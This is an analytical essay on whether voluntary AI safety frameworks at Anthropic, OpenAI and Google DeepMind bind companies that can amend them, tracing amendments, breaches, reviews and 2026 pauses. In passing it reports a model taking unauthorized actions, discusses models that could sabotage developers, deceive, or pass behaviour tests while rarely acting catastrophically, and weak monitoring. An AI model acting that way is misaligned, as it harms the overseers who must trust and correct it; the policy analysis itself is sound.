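# The argument that AI safety frameworks are not commitments because companies can amend them

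## What the critics say, and what a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and what safeguards it will put in place if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the texts by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

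The first companies to write AI safety frameworks did so voluntarily, and each company can rewrite its own. Some critics conclude that a framework is not a commitment at all, because a company can delete any rule that gets in its way. They can cite Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to stop training or releasing stronger models if the required safeguards were not ready.

### How a framework works

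The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that a developer state in advance what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. Such a level is usually called a capability threshold. Once a model reaches it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical rule of this kind for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices (anyone with basic training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company, and must also protect the model against theft. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold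 if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI applies these rules itself, and no regulator or outside auditor has a vote. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

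At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. The full text is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they had chosen them, and to follow what they had set out. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

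The Seoul text also allows the companies' approaches to change. Because the science is still developing, they "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. This condition applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. Read literally, the text allows a company to remove this promise from its framework if it publishes its reasons, although governments in 2024 may well have understood the promise to be firmer.

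The frameworks have had similar clauses from the start. In the opening lines of the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) announced a "public commitment to a concrete framework" and, in the same sentence, "one that will evolve over time". OpenAI wrote more bluntly, "The Preparedness Framework is a living document and will be updated." METR found some provision for updates in all twelve frameworks.

METR, which came up with the idea, also expected companies to amend their frameworks. In 2023 it asked only that changes should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". It suggested that developers include an exception for when reckless rivals were pressing ahead, provided they told their employees, their board and the authorities that they were using it and that their work was no longer safe. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own. The companies did not hide their power to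 amend, which anyone could read about, and the dispute is about what follows from it.

### The argument, and who makes it

Put as steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The company writes the rules, choosing both the thresholds and the safeguards.
2. The same company judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
3. If a rule becomes costly, say because it would hold up a release while competitors carry on, the company can change it.
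4. So the rules do not bind the company.

An early and uncompromising version came in July 2024. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), argued from the economics of the industry. Building the most advanced models takes enormous sums, and the investors and computing providers who supply them will not put up with safety rules that block returns. Even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety ends up acting as a profit maximizer, or it loses its backers. Policies like the RSP, they predicted, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In their view such a policy was a public write-up of internal management, valid for exactly as long as management wanted. They had little faith in outside pressure either, and pointed to Meta, which had no framework at the time and did not appear to be paying for it. (Meta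 has since published one.)

The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, came to the argument by keeping records. In February 2025, when the Seoul deadline arrived, it published a Seoul Commitment Tracker that rated each signatory's framework. Its press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy ran as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, criticized the companies without dismissing their efforts. The project's director, Tyler Johnston, called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and told the signatories to follow through. The report credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons. The project also runs Watchtower, an online dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

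By 2026 its tone had become harsher. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* used the Watchtower record to divide the failures into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them.

Her first case of evasion is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. That rating requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long stretches, an ability it had no robust way to test. The framework's text gives this defence a little support. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but does not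 make it a condition of the safeguard, which applies to large-scale use inside the company.

The other example is Google, which upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, from which Gallagher inferred that the upgraded mode had been running on a new, unannounced model.

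The example of a company ignoring its rules is xAI, which in August 2025 barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, and a week later released one with a rate of 71.9%. The example of a company changing its rules is Anthropic, which changed its rules on pausing. Gallagher attributes such results not to bad people but to competition between companies that write their own rules and grade their own performance, and predicts that the rules "will converge on the weakest". This prediction is about where the system is heading, so a given framework could still constrain a company to some degree in a given year, which the four-step form of the argument denies.

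Zach Stein-Perlman gave the shortest statement of the third step, though he did not rely on it much. In April 2024, he launched a website with *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that listed what AI companies should do for safety and scored them on it. He had no funding or staff, and he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. After OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, he remarked in an online discussion that "they can also just change the framework again at any time". He made this remark as an aside, unrelated to his main complaint that the safety standards were so vague that OpenAI would presumably always be able to say it met them. His longer post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes the same objection to the safeguards against misuse, saying it was unclear "what level of assurance would suffice".

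He also had doubts about a proposed public "wall of shame" for AI companies that backpedal on safety. He said it would discourage them from making specific promises that outsiders can check. He pointed out that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any, yet only the first would end up on the wall. He worried less about clear violations than about policies so weak that a company could follow them and still be unsafe.

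His point shows why it helps to distinguish vagueness, breach and amendment. A breach is conduct that violates the framework as worded at the time, which is what the xAI figures suggest. An amendment changes the wording, so that a release which would have been a breach in January is compliant in March. When Meta promised to secure its models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", the vague wording left it very little to break and no reason to rewrite. Counting amendments alone would therefore rank the vaguest frameworks best. If a company deletes a rule, the old wording must have ruled out something the company wanted to do or thought it might. For the same reason, a precise rule that a company can amend may constrain it more than a permanent rule with no definite meaning.

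### Three senses of "binding"

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what "binding" means. A framework might bind a company because a court or regulator can enforce it, because the company must follow a procedure before changing it, or because breaking or weakening it would damage the company's reputation.

No regulator enforces a framework that is purely voluntary, and the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as a "voluntary framework". But the law can require a company to follow a framework that the company is free to amend. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The legislature attached these duties to a document it expected companies to keep rewriting, though how effective the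 duties are is a separate question.

Procedures for amending a framework vary considerably between companies. Under the version of Anthropic's RSP that METR compared in 2025, the board had to approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic also had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences in a change log. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and management decides. Microsoft makes its updates public "where appropriate", while xAI says only that it intends to publish them.

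A strict procedure is useful because it makes a company amend its framework openly, but it cannot make the company keep a rule. If a company must publish an amendment before relying on it, it cannot release a model that breaches its framework and change the wording afterwards, and outsiders can compare the two versions. With no notice and no log of changes, the critics' inference is nearly right, because the company could drop a rule as soon as it became inconvenient. But even under a strict procedure, the people who approve changes are mostly company insiders, and the paperwork does little to slow them down. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

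Reputation is harder to measure. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning earlier promises to pause at danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Yet the same reviewers ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+, and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. Their grades combine 37 indicators, so they don't isolate the effect of a single amendment. Still, few audiences care more about pausing, and if dropping the promise were ruinous to a company's standing, one would expect these grades to reflect it.

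Frameworks do seem to influence decisions inside the companies. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. That pressure would not have existed if nobody had felt bound by the rule. It applied to the test results as much as to the company's conduct, which is not reassuring, though Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company slowed its work on larger models and paused one kind of training for two weeks because of a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

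More systematic evidence is available for an older set of promises, the eight voluntary pledges that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. There was no penalty for ignoring the pledges, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen signatories. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

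OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13.3%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

A score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, since most of the pledges did not require companies to publish evidence. Nor does earning a point show that a pledge changed anything. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but the market rewards such reporting anyway. Wang and colleagues could not observe what the companies would have done had they signed nothing, so the study cannot establish whether unenforced promises affect conduct.

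The record on the White House pledges bears on the third step of the critics' argument. The pledges were a shared text that no company could rewrite on its own, but the record was still patchy. The leaders could show that they had done most of what they promised, while many of the others could show half or less. The power to amend therefore cannot explain the difference between OpenAI and Apple.

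## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to a policy of disclosure

Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023, according to the changelog in the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Several of the changes concern AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the numbered tiers of safeguards around which Anthropic built the first policy. ASL-2 applied to ordinary models, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

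| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Less detailed rules for tests and safeguards; more time between tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New capability thresholds; end of the promise to define each ASL in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders exempt from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; end of the pause commitment |
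| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause at any time |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More say for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; duty to disclose redactions |

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy when it published version 2.0, and reported several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and in one area the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the breaches had put people at little risk. In the new version, it loosened two rules it had failed to meet, extending the deadline to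 six months and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may well have been sensible, since a team that must test every three months has little time to improve its tests.

### Two amendments in the spring of 2025

In 2023 Anthropic did not know what safeguards much more capable models would need. It left the higher levels largely undefined and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always have a plan for the next level.

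Version 2.1 ended that promise. "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations", Anthropic wrote in the changelog, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, and the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had dropped the 2023 promise.

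Anthropic had disclosed the change, though not prominently. The policy's changelog records it, but the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise and not the one it replaced. The site has a marked-up comparison for version 2.2 but not for 2.1. The practical loss was modest. In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. It therefore did part of what it had promised, by describing some of the abilities that would call for more than ASL-3.

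Anthropic next amended its ASL-3 security standard, which is supposed to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The only insiders the standard had exempted were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

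Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that broadly defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model anyway, and that in the scenario for automated AI research, the model sabotages its developer from the inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

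These are reasonable arguments, but they were just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard, and Anthropic did not explain in the changelog what had changed by May. It may have been unable to meet the old wording, or to show that it did, although it never gave this as its reason. Because the amendment came first, the announcement was not a breach, though it might have been one a week and a half earlier. This is an example of the third step in the critics' argument, although the rule was fairly minor.

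### The end of the pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central rule of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In the notes to version 2.0, it reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

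Version 3.0 instead has two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do. The other sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these stricter measures "unilaterally." The two lists can differ widely. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections of roughly ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations with governments. For the industry, it recommends protections strong enough that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model.

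Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
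- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

This doesn't cover the situation that most people in the field worry about, in which several companies have similarly advanced AI and at least one is careless. Anthropic has said only that it "would strongly consider" a delay in that case, without promising one.

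Anthropic now promises mostly disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other areas. Anthropic says that, "rather than being hard commitments", these are public targets that it will grade itself on. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards it has, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it considers a model seriously dangerous, it must acknowledge this even when competitors' models are no safer. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one.

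The Roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws) combined. Anthropic assessed its own work, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison covering five months of bounties.

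### The case for dropping it, and the reply

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to TIME. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him as saying that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic dropped the promise in anticipation of this choice, which it concedes in the policy that no company has yet faced.

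The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. The threshold for automated research was hard to apply too. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". (It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.) Such a subjective judgement can easily give way to the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described.

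Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic points out that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but chose to change the policy openly instead. Loose definitions would have drawn far less criticism, so this is probably its hardest argument to dismiss.

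In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version, wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. He wrote that the policy was meant to make the company put effort into safeguards, and there is some evidence that it did. Anthropic credits the old ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop better classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. But Karnofsky also conceded that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

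Critics replied that the impression had not come from careless reading. Some reported that Anthropic employees had told them privately that the policy was binding. Outsiders cannot check these conversations, and the employees may have sincerely believed what they said.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that people had relied on the promise to pause, whatever the small print allowed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reported that some now considered companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has inadvertently given him some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned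 down. He doesn't name a practice, but the pause commitment was one of the best known. A company that uses its promises to recruit people encourages them to rely on those promises, so a clause allowing future changes does not fully answer their complaint.

In a second post, Mowshowitz examined the new text closely and concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. His conclusion is close to right about releases, but the duties to publish are more definite, and Anthropic could be caught breaking them.

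### The disclosure rules in use

The first serious test was Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

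Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have come away too reassured, and without METR would not have known it. But the terms of the review were poor. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, though it did neither and prompted only minor changes. In a full external review under version 3.4, the reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential. Anthropic did not yet have to commission such a review, because it did not think its models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

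In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold requires progress to double, and according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the unredacted figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

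In a filing for its stock market listing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is awkward for a policy built on disclosure, although Anthropic said that further reports would follow. However, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July to exclude steady progress, even if AI was sustaining it, and still declared the threshold met. A company determined to avoid that declaration could have amended the definition again.

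The February change made a difference here. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed safeguards beyond ASL-3 if AI research accelerated dramatically, and it would have had to stop without them. Version 3.4 defines that acceleration differently, so the comparison is rough. It requires Anthropic to commission an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers models capable of such acceleration. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats. But it has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its rivals are demonstrably safe, and neither seems true. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

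### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic has paused anyway, more than once. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported a partial halt on September 1. Then, on November 30, Amodei announced several measures that some of the press coverage ran together:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse.
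- It had delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

The six-week delay applies only to the training. Amodei gave no date for ending the release pause, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), the training delay was a precaution and not a response to a security incident, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with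 its progress by January.

Amodei calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral", and the policy supports that description. Neither of the two situations in which Anthropic must delay seems to apply. The closest thing to a requirement is Anthropic's plan to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, but Amodei was describing a higher standard for more capable models. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it used that freedom here.

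The pauses still count against the prediction that a company will drop caution as soon as it becomes expensive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but Hermle and Leicht would have expected investors to react differently.

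Amodei presents such decisions as a habit, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz is less sure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written during a dispute over a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill, covered Amodei's public reply in October to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz referred back to that exchange in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and wrote that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The old promise was supposed to remove this uncertainty by settling in advance when the company would stop.

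Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can end the release pause. Under version 3.4, they make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may then develop or release. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly afterwards. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

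## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: amendments that loosen and amendments that tighten

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. It replaced this on April 15, 2025 with version 2, which loosened some rules and tightened others. In August 2026 it announced that further changes were coming, but it does not appear to have published a third version.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
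|---|---|---|
| Release | Only models rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place | Models at the High threshold too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only models rated "high" or lower with safeguards in place | Critical models too, with sufficient safeguards; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
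| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning mentioned only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it |
| Misalignment | One sentence, on Critical models | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity |
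| Careless rivals | No clause | Lower safeguards allowed, under conditions |

OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had relied on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, but it expected that to end soon, so it needed to plan safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that it was also able to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and wanted automated tests that could keep up. Finally, it cited what it and other companies had learned from using such frameworks.

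### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

The new release rule looks like the largest concession partly because the two versions of the framework rate different things. The first limited both release and development based on a model's risk level, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. A "high" rating ruled out release, but this applied to the score OpenAI gave a model after retesting it with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if the safeguards lowered its score enough. OpenAI now rates the model's underlying ability and judges the safeguards separately.

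In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the old approach "deeply confused". He pointed out that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them with a jailbreak. The new rule makes more sense, but it is also harder to break, because OpenAI itself decides when it has "sufficiently" minimized a risk. The old rule depended on whether a score was above or below a threshold.

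The removal of persuasion attracted more attention, including in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under the 2023 framework, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now tracks only risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that much of the problem needs a response from society as a whole. It deals with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. None of these would delay a release the way a tracked risk can.

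Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning because the need for a response from society does not excuse OpenAI. Stein-Perlman, who is generally no less critical of OpenAI, thought the removal was right, although he had some worries about models that manipulate and deceive. So not everyone agreed that the deleted rule was necessary. Still, OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that dropped the category, so the category's failure to meet them is not much of an independent reason for dropping it.

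OpenAI moved two other risks to a new list of "research categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, which it says nobody can study fully without classified information. The other is a model's ability to act on its own over long stretches, which OpenAI moved because it did not think its account of the danger was mature enough. That ability later became central to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

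The least visible change concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for the relevant kind of misuse, since an attacker might do the same. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that version 2 no longer required this and that OpenAI had left it out of its list of changes. The announcement does not mention it. OpenAI now promises to estimate what an attacker could get a model to do, which might include fine-tuning "if the weights will be released".

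One argument for the narrower rule is that people cannot freely fine-tune a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. The framework applies again if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model and the earlier safety reports no longer fit the model as a result. Another argument is that more frequent releases may have made the old tests too slow. OpenAI's announcement made neither argument.

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had never kept its promises about fine-tuned versions and independent audits. He calls the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". OpenAI seems to have ignored the rules first and deleted them later, whereas critics usually describe a company amending a rule so that it can do something the rule forbids. Outsiders could at least call OpenAI's conduct a breach while the old text was in place.

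### What it tightened, and Stein-Perlman's verdict

Version 2 improves most clearly on misalignment. The 2023 framework dealt almost entirely with people misusing a released model. Version 2 added the safeguards against misalignment at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It also requires OpenAI to write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, and assesses the remaining risk. If OpenAI releases a model above the High threshold, it must publish information about the safeguards, though it may redact or summarize that information.

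OpenAI acknowledges that its reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria. The companies' rules therefore influence one another, as Gallagher assumes in predicting that they will converge on the weakest. The reports made OpenAI's framework stricter, while the criteria loosened it by helping OpenAI to drop persuasion.

Stein-Perlman judged the new framework "clearly better" than the old one, with a more sensible structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he also thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because it was vague. For a High model, the safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which he thought would be the right standard for any dangerous model at any level.

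The framework gives examples of evidence that would count, but OpenAI does not specify how many are required. For misalignment, the examples include tests of the model's behavior. Stein-Perlman replied that a model that takes a catastrophic action only rarely could pass such tests and still take it after release. He also expected OpenAI's leaders to get their way regardless of what the Safety Advisory Group or the board thought.

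### The clause on careless rivals

Version 2 also covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
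- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

METR had suggested a similar exception in 2023. Publishing such an exception is arguably more honest than making a strict promise and deleting it when a rival gets ahead, because everyone can read the conditions in advance. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause, though he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival. He thought a public promise to disclose the adjustment was better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

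The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it probably slows such a race more than it prevents one. If every careful company had this clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above the least careful company's. The second condition would do little to stop them, because the danger would already exist.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this ordinary judgement, so in principle a careless competitor could lead it to accept weaker safeguards without announcing anything.

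### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached a Critical threshold and that it expected to update the framework again before one did. The update mattered because OpenAI had described the safeguards a High model needs but had not yet worked out those for a Critical model.

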